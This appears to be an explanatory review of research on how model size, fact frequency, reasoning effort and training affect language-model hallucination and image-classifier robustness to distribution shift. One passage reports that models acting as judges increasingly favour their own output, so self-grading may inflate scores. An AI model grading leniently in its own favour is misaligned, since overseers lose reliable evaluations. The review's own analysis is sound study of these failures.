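Training on new facts could erase old ones. A model trained only on who wrote which book recalled 76.1% of those facts. After further training on company longitudes, it recalled none of them. Ordinary pretraining mixes its material, so the forgetting should be less severe, but a model still has to retain a rare fact for a long time between appearances.

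Larger models appear to be better at learning from rare examples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. They also tested inserting the same total number of examples in bunches, and the models learned less well when the gaps between bunches were longer.

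Huang and colleagues argue that training on common material overwrites what a small model has just learned from a rare example, so it has to start again each time. A larger model has enough capacity to master the common material, which then causes only weak updates, so traces of the rare example last until the next one. The inserted tasks required the models to apply rules to new cases, so this is evidence about rare skills more than rare facts. Huang and colleagues also point out that adding more examples of a rare task might be cheaper than training a bigger model.

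### Mixing facts with web text

The 2024 experiments mostly trained models on facts and nothing else. In one important exception, by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven out of every eight training tokens were junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Showing each fact 1,000 times recovered most of the loss. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

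In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) replaced the junk with real web text and trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that knowledge rose abruptly at thresholds instead of growing smoothly. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million invented biographies when these made up 30% of its training text, but about 80% of their facts when the share was 40%. Below the threshold, longer training hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after training on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 140 million bits, and the biographies needed only about 15 million if each took roughly as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

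Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Training favours whatever reduces the prediction error most per unit of capacity. Web text contains so many useful patterns that a small model gains more from learning those than from memorising biographies. As the model grows, the remaining patterns in web text become less valuable, until at some point the biographies are worth storing. For a single fact, this gives a minimum frequency that depends on model size M:

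minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(1 + α)

Here α describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. The experiment gave 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Under a power law, much of the long tail is still too rare to clear even the lower threshold. If facts follow the exponent of 1.24 that Smith and colleagues estimated for academic concepts, ten times the parameters would reduce the combined frequency of the facts below the threshold by about 40%, close to the 36% cut in the unseen share from ten times the data. Both figures are rough, and the two gains don't simply add up, because a bigger model can't learn a fact that its data lacks.

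How often a fact appears in training can matter more than the amount of data. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the share of biographies in the training text the same, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they added condensed versions of Wikipedia biographies that gave only the name, birth date and occupation, the model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

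### From triplets to the web

The knowledge-graph experiment makes common facts look harder to learn than they are from web text, and rare facts look easier. A well-known fact appears on the web thousands of times in different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording hardly affects capacity, which was almost the same when a language model had rewritten each biography 40 times. In their earlier work, models that had read each biography in only one wording could recite it but could hardly answer questions about it. Much new web text also repeats familiar facts, so adding it need not raise the hallucination rate as adding triplets did, as Hron and colleagues also suspect.

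A fact that appears on a single web page is much harder for a model to learn than a triplet. The model trains on it once or a few times, among text about everything else, while the 5% result took at least 100 passes over data that contained only facts. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of any chatbot's error rate, and it is probably far too low for rare facts.

The dependence on size and repetition also seems to hold in released models. Smith and colleagues found that recall of scholarly references rises with model size and with the frequency of the topic. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar relationship with size across 93 open-weight models of up to 1,600 billion parameters. Newer models were not clearly better than older ones of the same size at recalling obscure facts, so better training has not replaced parameters for this kind of recall as it has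 for reasoning.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) comes closest to combining natural text with full knowledge of its contents. Gottesman and colleagues labelled the people, places and other entities throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on it. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the two entities involved often appeared together in the text, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better mainly on the frequent pairs. OLMo-2-1B, which is similar in size but trained on far more text, scored 74% on frequent pairs and 13.9% on all questions. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the difference between the models mostly to rare facts. A test limited to frequent pairs would have missed most of both models' failures.

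## Comparisons of released language models of different sizes

Few researchers can afford to train a series of very large models for an experiment. Most evidence about models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters therefore comes from models that developers have already released. These cover a much wider range of sizes than the models in controlled experiments, but a bigger model is often also newer, with different data and post-training.

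Post-training is the most serious confound, and it matters more in tests that let models abstain. The number of false answers in those tests depends on how often the models guess as well as on their knowledge, and a developer can change how often a model guesses without changing its size. Results depend mainly on the models' knowledge when a test gives them no real chance to abstain. Comparing models from a single family helps if the developer trained them in the same way at about the same time.

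### Recall of scholarly references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The prompt required a list with no commentary, so the models had little opportunity to abstain, and only one refused a topic outright.

A program called SourceVerify, which Smith co-founded, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues. Any detail that contradicted the catalogue counted against the reference. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant, and the two scores together gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Four people checked 288 of the references and found that the program passed no fabricated ones but failed to confirm 17 real papers, all of which the models had cited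 with some mistake.

Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to the 16 "dense" models, which use all of their parameters for every token. These came from four families and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%.

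Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets, and making a topic ten times rarer subtracts 0.46. The formula therefore gives a model ten times larger the same score on a topic about 1,650 times rarer (10^(1.48/0.46)). For example, a model with 40 billion parameters on a topic with a million works gets the same score, 0.49, as a model with 400 billion parameters on a topic with about 600 works.

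The figure of 1,650 is imprecise because its exponent is the ratio of two estimated coefficients. Shifting both by one standard error in opposite directions gives a range of about 600 to 5,500. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title matched a real paper, the coefficients changed to 2.08 and 0.52, which gives 10,000.

The larger model does not necessarily know individual facts that are 1,650 times rarer, because the models chose which papers to cite, and even a small topic may have a few well-known ones. Gu and colleagues' controlled experiments suggested that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Citation counts suggest an even smaller difference. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median number of citations fell by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in model size. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with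 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

The types of error also changed with size. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, mostly filled in templates. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of references that SourceVerify fully confirmed rose from 30% to 72%, and the share it could not confirm at all fell from 42% to 13%. The rest, which were real papers with wrong details or cases that the program could not settle, fell from 28% to 15%. This last group therefore made up a larger proportion of the references that were not fully confirmed for the 405-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one.

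A model with a high average score can still recall rare topics poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1,600 billion parameters, had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on the rarer topic of rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50,000 billion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic. The published coefficients give about 33,000 billion, and both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used in the fit. Kandpal and colleagues had already found in 2023 that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the entity concerned.

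Differences in training also had a sizeable effect. Models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23. On the steepest part of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raises quality by about 0.37, so a difference of 0.23 corresponds to making a model roughly four times larger. Training differences matter even among models that share their pretraining, since one of the same-size comparisons was between the 405-billion-parameter Llama and another group's fine-tuned version of it.

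### Accuracy and hallucination rate on the same test

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, lets models abstain. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. If its public questions had leaked into training data, models should do better on them than on its private ones. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was only 0.2 points, in favour of the private questions.

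Smith and colleagues and Li both found that recall increases with size, so larger models should know more of the answers. The hallucination rate does not follow size in the same way. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate in the current ranking, about 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%, roughly seven times that of LFM3-1.7B.

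Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4%, so at most 4% of its answers to the whole test can be wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate of 4.2% is the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 66%, because its net score would then exceed 64 and put it in the top three, and Fable 5.2 at different settings holds all three places. These limits are narrow enough to compare the Gemini models with Fable. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical small model with LFM3's hallucination rate and an assumed accuracy of 10%.

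| | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 45–66% | 10% |
| Wrong | 12% | 1.4–2.3% | 7% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 13% | 2–5% | 42% |
| Net score | 67 | 43–64 | 3 |

A low hallucination rate can mean little on its own. The invented model makes fewer errors than Fable because it declines most questions, but 42% of the answers it does give are wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs that percentage, which the hallucination rate doesn't provide.

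Accuracy is the right measure if a person will check every answer, for instance when looking for leads in a literature search. The overall error rate is more useful if the answers feed directly into a database, because it gives the number of false entries per question. The hallucination rate is best for studying how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. But it compares models on different questions, because it covers only those each model failed to answer correctly. For Fable, these are 21% of the questions, and they are probably harder on average than the ones a weaker model fails.

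The best choice of model depends on how much harm an error does. Fable is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a right one, as the net score assumes. Given the ranges in the table, Carbon becomes the better choice once the harm is somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times the benefit. In medicine or law, the harm could easily be greater than that.

None of this shows how much of Google's low rate comes from size. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher score on a broad index of abilities partly to less hallucination, but Google could have reduced hallucination by training the model to abstain more often. LFM3's rate shows that a model doesn't have to be large to abstain.

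### Programming requests that nobody can fulfil

*Refusing the Impossible* tests whether models recognise that they should decline a request. Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests contradicted a theorem, such as asking for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that didn't exist. The models also received 91 close copies that could be fulfilled, to catch any model that refused everything. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to these copies.

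A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The table gives the share of responses that were hallucinations. The last column covers only a subset of the invented names, those of packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

| Model size | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | JavaScript and Rust packages |
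|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The training data may explain the difference. Many textbooks and lecture notes explain that no program can compress every file, so a larger model can learn this and apply it. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist, so the model has to recognize that a plausible name is not among the packages it has learned. This resembles the problem of telling true statements from false ones in Guo and Li's theory.

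One request was for instructions on using "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models also treated the package as real or invented similar details. Attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install their malicious code.

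Model size and release date are hard to separate in these results because the four smallest models came out in 2023 or 2024 and the five largest in 2025 or 2026. Grouping the published rates for all requests by year makes the effect of size look weaker. Among the 2025 models, the average hallucination rate was about 60% for the five with 14–32 billion parameters and 50% for the two with at least 80 billion. Among the 2026 models, it was about 35% for the two smaller ones and 34% for the three larger ones. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that better training accounts for a good part of the overall trend.

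Dasu and colleagues consider OpenAI's two gpt-oss models the cleanest comparison, since the two share a training recipe. The versions with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on invented names (80% against 79%). In the same data, however, Qwen2.5-Coder's rate fell from 69% with 7 billion parameters to 37% with 32 billion, and both versions date from 2024.

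The design of gpt-oss may explain part of this discrepancy. Both versions are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). Smith and colleagues found that total parameters fit the results well for recalling references. Recognising an impossible request may depend more on the computation per token, in which case the gpt-oss pair tests only a small increase in scale. This is only a guess, because there are just two pairs to compare.

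Model size also did not change how the hallucinations would show up. About 47% would make the program fail before it ran, usually because it relied on a package or function that didn't exist. Another 43% would let the program run normally, with a false claim only in the comments, a function's name or the explanation. Ordinary software tests wouldn't catch these claims, because they check what a program does, not whether its description is true.

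### False claims that accumulate in long answers

Chakrabarti studied whether models become less accurate as they write, which short questions can't show. The study covered three model families and used biographies, answers to open-ended questions from a set called LongFact++, and descriptions of subjects that had come up in real conversations with chatbots (a set called WildHallucinations). A version of Claude split the texts into claims and checked them against web searches or, for WildHallucinations, a fixed collection of pages.

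The claim that bigger models are less reliable rests largely on the relative rise in false claims over an answer. For the Qwen3 family, the published figures imply these rates at the start and the end:

| Parameters | LongFact++: start → end | WildHallucinations: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% → 57% | 66% → 88% |
| 4 billion | 27% → 49% | 59% → 82% |
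| 8 billion | 21% → 42% | 50% → 87% |
| 14 billion | 19% → 34% | 54% → 70% |
| 32 billion | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |

On LongFact++, the share of claims in the whole answer that were supported rose from 37% for the smallest model to 75% for the largest, so by this measure reliability improved with size.

The relative measure also puts larger models at a disadvantage. A model that starts with 89% false claims can get at most 12% worse in relative terms, whereas one that starts with 11% can get several times worse. In percentage points, the rise on LongFact++ was 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest, so it did not keep growing with model size.

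Odds, meaning the number of false claims for every true one, do not have this ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds rose over the course of an answer by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 2.7 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 3.1 for the one with 32 billion. On the biographies, this factor did not consistently increase with model size, and in the OLMo family the effect was smaller in the larger model. Accumulation seems stronger in medium-sized models than in very small ones, but there is much less evidence that it keeps strengthening in larger models.

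The WildHallucinations results are more concerning because the rate of false claims at the end of answers fell only from 92% to 85% between the smallest and largest models, while the rate at the start fell by about half. The estimates come from 48 subjects, and the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion-parameter one, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they suggest that larger models may improve much less towards the end of long answers about the kinds of subjects users ask about.

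Chakrabarti also found that in answers with both true and false claims, the model with 8 billion parameters was 1.7 times as likely to make a false claim directly after a false one as after a true one. For the model with 0.6 billion, the factor was 1.1. But the larger model was still less likely to follow one false claim with another, at about 50% compared with 80% for the smaller model.

To test whether early errors cause later ones, Chakrabarti used a larger model to guide a smaller one as it generated text. The method made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, without changing their average disagreement. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. This is good evidence that some of these errors come from how a model chooses its words and not only from missing knowledge, though the guidance also brings in information from the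 larger, better-informed model.

Evaluations need to cover whole answers. Checking only the opening of each answer would greatly underestimate the largest Qwen3 model's false claims, though it would be much less misleading for the smallest model.

### How long documented weaknesses last

Some well-known failures have largely disappeared in newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% were about as strong as before, and 6% had grown stronger. Most had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

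The results depend on the kind of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation. The finding that models miscount letters also no longer holds in general. Models still invent package names and hallucinate in specialised fields, though less than before, which fits the results of *Refusing the Impossible*.

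The near-disappearance of fake citations is consistent with the imperfect scores that Smith and colleagues gave even to the best models, because their test was harder. They asked for ten references on every topic, however obscure, and took off points for wrong details, while a model writing a literature review can choose works that it knows well. Repeating an old test shows that models have overcome the failure under the original conditions, but a harder version may still bring it out.

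These trends follow release dates, so they show the combined effect of size, data, post-training and everything else that developers changed. Developers may also have fixed some weaknesses sooner because they had read about them. Researchers tend to publish effects that are striking in the models of the time, and these effects would probably look weaker in a different set of models even without general progress. Most importantly for undetected failures, all 50 findings were already known, so their decline can't be used to estimate how many other weaknesses remain undocumented.

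In one of the three findings that grew stronger, models acting as judges favour their own output more than before. If developers use a model to grade its own answers or those of a closely related model, a better score could partly reflect more lenient grading.

### Reasoning time

In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than the older o1. Reasoning itself may have contributed to the increase, but the models also differed in training. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini also reasons before it answers, yet it gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini. A fairer test changes only the amount of reasoning within the same model.

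In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. One of the paper's illustrations describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model that relies on the strong association between Einstein and relativity may overlook the "not" and choose Einstein.

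They also asked separately about the two facts needed to decide each question. This made it possible to distinguish errors by a model that apparently knew both facts from errors where it got at least one of them wrong. Each cell below gives the error rate with less reasoning and then with more:

| Model | All questions | Both facts known | At least one fact not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 19.0% → 2.6% | 39.7% → 28.9% |
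| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 34.5% → 6.0% | 41.3% → 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 7.9% → 6.2% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.1% | 2.0% → 2.6% | 19.0% → 27.3% |

More reasoning greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek and made little difference for GPT and Gemini. Gemini's increase of 19 questions could be due to chance. Its low error rate calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to help write the questions.

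More reasoning helped most on questions where the model already knew the facts. Claude's errors fell by 86% on those questions but by only 27% on the others. More reasoning also helped models answer the separate questions about facts, so the two groups don't contain exactly the same questions at both settings. Still, one would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a model use its knowledge but can't supply a fact it never learned. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight combinations of model and setting.

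Because the models had to pick one of two names, this experiment doesn't show whether reasoning makes them more willing to abstain. The code study allowed refusals, and its results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Coder of the same size. But MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 23%. It was also the only model that did much better on invented names, though it still fabricated half of the JavaScript and Rust packages.

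On 28 of 361 prompts, MiniMax-M3 used its entire allowance of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of them but still gave no answer to the other five. A test that counts only false statements would miss this failure, although the user waits a long time and gets no result.

Extra reasoning seems to bring small gains on knowledge tests for current frontier models. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% at "high" effort to 79% at "max", and its net score from 64 to 67, which implies that the overall error rate falls from about 13% to 12%. The hallucination rate stays at about 57%, so even at maximum effort the model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

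## Image models on data unlike their training data

A model can fail because it never learned a fact, such as a person's birthday that was missing from a chatbot's training data. It can also fail on something it has learned well that appears in an unfamiliar form, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs has to recognise a drawing of one. Image classifiers provide some of the clearest evidence on this second kind of failure. For years, most learned from the same public dataset, so researchers could tell what inputs were new to them, which is rarely possible with a chatbot.

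That dataset is ImageNet. The commonly used version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". A classifier has to name a category for every test photograph, so it can't avoid errors by abstaining.

### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers do equally well on new photographs of the same kind. They collected pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, choosing ones uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers checked the labels, following the original instructions. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

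Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the model's top five guesses, the drop was as large as the gain from about five years of progress.

The drop is too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point. A decade of tuning models to the old test doesn't explain it either, because the newest models would then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation is the photographs themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. People score about the same on both sets, as Taori, Dave and colleagues note in *Measuring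 Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). So a slight difference in how the pictures were chosen, which hardly matters to people, lowered the models' scores by more than ten points.

Researchers call a distribution shift natural when the new images differ from the training data only because of how, when or where people collected them, and synthetic when someone has altered the images by computer, for example by adding noise or blur.

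### Accuracy on the line

The scores on the two ImageNet tests lie close to a straight line. In percentages,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Some of the shifts came from real applications, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 (an R² of 0.996, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line) and for the satellite images (0.984). The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models that were not.

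The most important result for scaling comes from CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten categories. Miller and colleagues varied model size, training time and the share of the training data used, from 1% to 80%. These changes only moved the models along the line. More scale of this kind therefore reduces errors on shifted data, but only by as much as one would predict from the improvement on ordinary data.

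Miller and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for a simple case. Suppose each image is a point in a space with a great many dimensions, two categories form round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat surface. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the surface, so the push has little effect. The rest of the shift affects every classifier in the same way:

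Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets 81.5% on the shifted data, and a model with 97.5% gets 91.5%.

In this example, the gap between the two tests narrows from 8.5 points to 6. But errors on the ordinary test fall by three quarters, from 10% to 2.5%, while errors on the shifted test fall by a little over half, from 18.5% to 8.5%. The shifted error rate therefore rises from less than twice the ordinary rate to more than three times it. The pattern is milder in the real models. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested, errors fell by 61% on the original test and 50% on the new one. As models improve, an ordinary test can therefore underestimate their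 errors on shifted data by a growing factor.

### Effective robustness

A better score on shifted data need not mean a smaller gap. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both but loses 14 points from the shift instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as

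ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy achieve. Using the ImageNetV2 line for β gives these results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

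Model X is above the line and Model Y is below it, but Y is still the better choice for a user who cares only about shifted data, because it is slightly more accurate on that data. Effective robustness shows whether a change in training did more than raise general accuracy, but it can rise while a model gets worse. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately manipulated images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but were about 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable models without that training.

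Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Robustness to computer-made distortions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness to ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, a network trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted to standard models predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the line. Cutting the number of ImageNet training images by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness (accuracy above the line) unchanged.

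Tests built from one model's mistakes can exaggerate progress. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a popular network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Much of that improvement probably occurred because other models make different mistakes.

### CLIP and the source of its robustness

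In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which was far more accurate on several shifted tests than its ordinary accuracy would predict. It had learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model was trained to pick out which of 32,768 candidate texts belonged to an image. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the best match. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training photographs, and narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, it lost 6 points of accuracy instead of the usual 12.

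OpenAI then trained a classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet data. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10% but did not improve average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. A developer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have thought the model had improved substantially.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately:

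- **Captions in training.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the text and another on the category labels. Both followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.
- **The wording of the phrases.** Over a hundred variations changed CLIP's accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness came only from making the model less accurate.
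- **The training objective.** Other models that learned by matching related items, but trained only on ImageNet, showed little or no effective robustness.
- **The images.** They trained a model on 15 million Flickr images without using any captions, then taught it categories from the 11% of images whose text named exactly one. Its ImageNet accuracy was 35.7% and its average on shifted tests 18.8%. CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

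These results make a strong case that the robustness came from the variety of images, but a weaker case that dataset size didn't matter. Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on size and relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset all lie on the same line. Those subsets were smaller than ImageNet, whereas CLIP's dataset was about 300 times larger than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues suggest that size might start to matter only in bigger datasets. The evidence shows that more of the same data doesn't raise effective robustness, but a developer who collects more of the web usually gets more kinds of images too.

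The added variety also has to be relevant to the shift. Miller and colleagues found that training models on ImageNet first put them on a different line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet's many camera angles help models handle photographs from cameras in new places, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

### Did web data solve the problem or make the tests familiar?

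Varied training data could help a model learn features that work for any style of image, or it could just contain the styles in the test. A sketch is unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but web data contains many sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the images in a popular sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate and 35% on those without a similar image in the training data.

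They then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, which was 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model with the same accuracy on ordinary images but trained only on ImageNet would score about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

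But the method removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a sketch in the test, so plenty of other drawings remained. Some of the same researchers removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 6.4% of the images left over from a version of the 2023 experiment were renditions. They also removed photographs they found in the rendition tests.

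They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, although accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than with the random sample. Most of the apparent generalisation to drawings therefore depended on training with drawings. Accuracy on an entirely unseen style might be even lower than 17.8%, because the classifier was about 98% precise and the training data may still have included a million or so images that were not ordinary photographs.

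More data did not close this gap. On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on photographs stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random samples as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. At a constant ratio, the difference in percentage points grows as both kinds of model improve. If the random-sample model went from 20% to 40%, the photograph-only model would go from 8% to 16%, and the difference would double from 12 points to 24. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold for larger datasets, which is plausible, but they tested only a 14-fold range, and web datasets now contain billions of images. Repeating the experiment with a leading model of 2026 would require its training data, which developers rarely publish.

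Scale did help in one respect, because models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A large general dataset may not prepare a model for a new style, but it lets the model learn that style from fewer examples.

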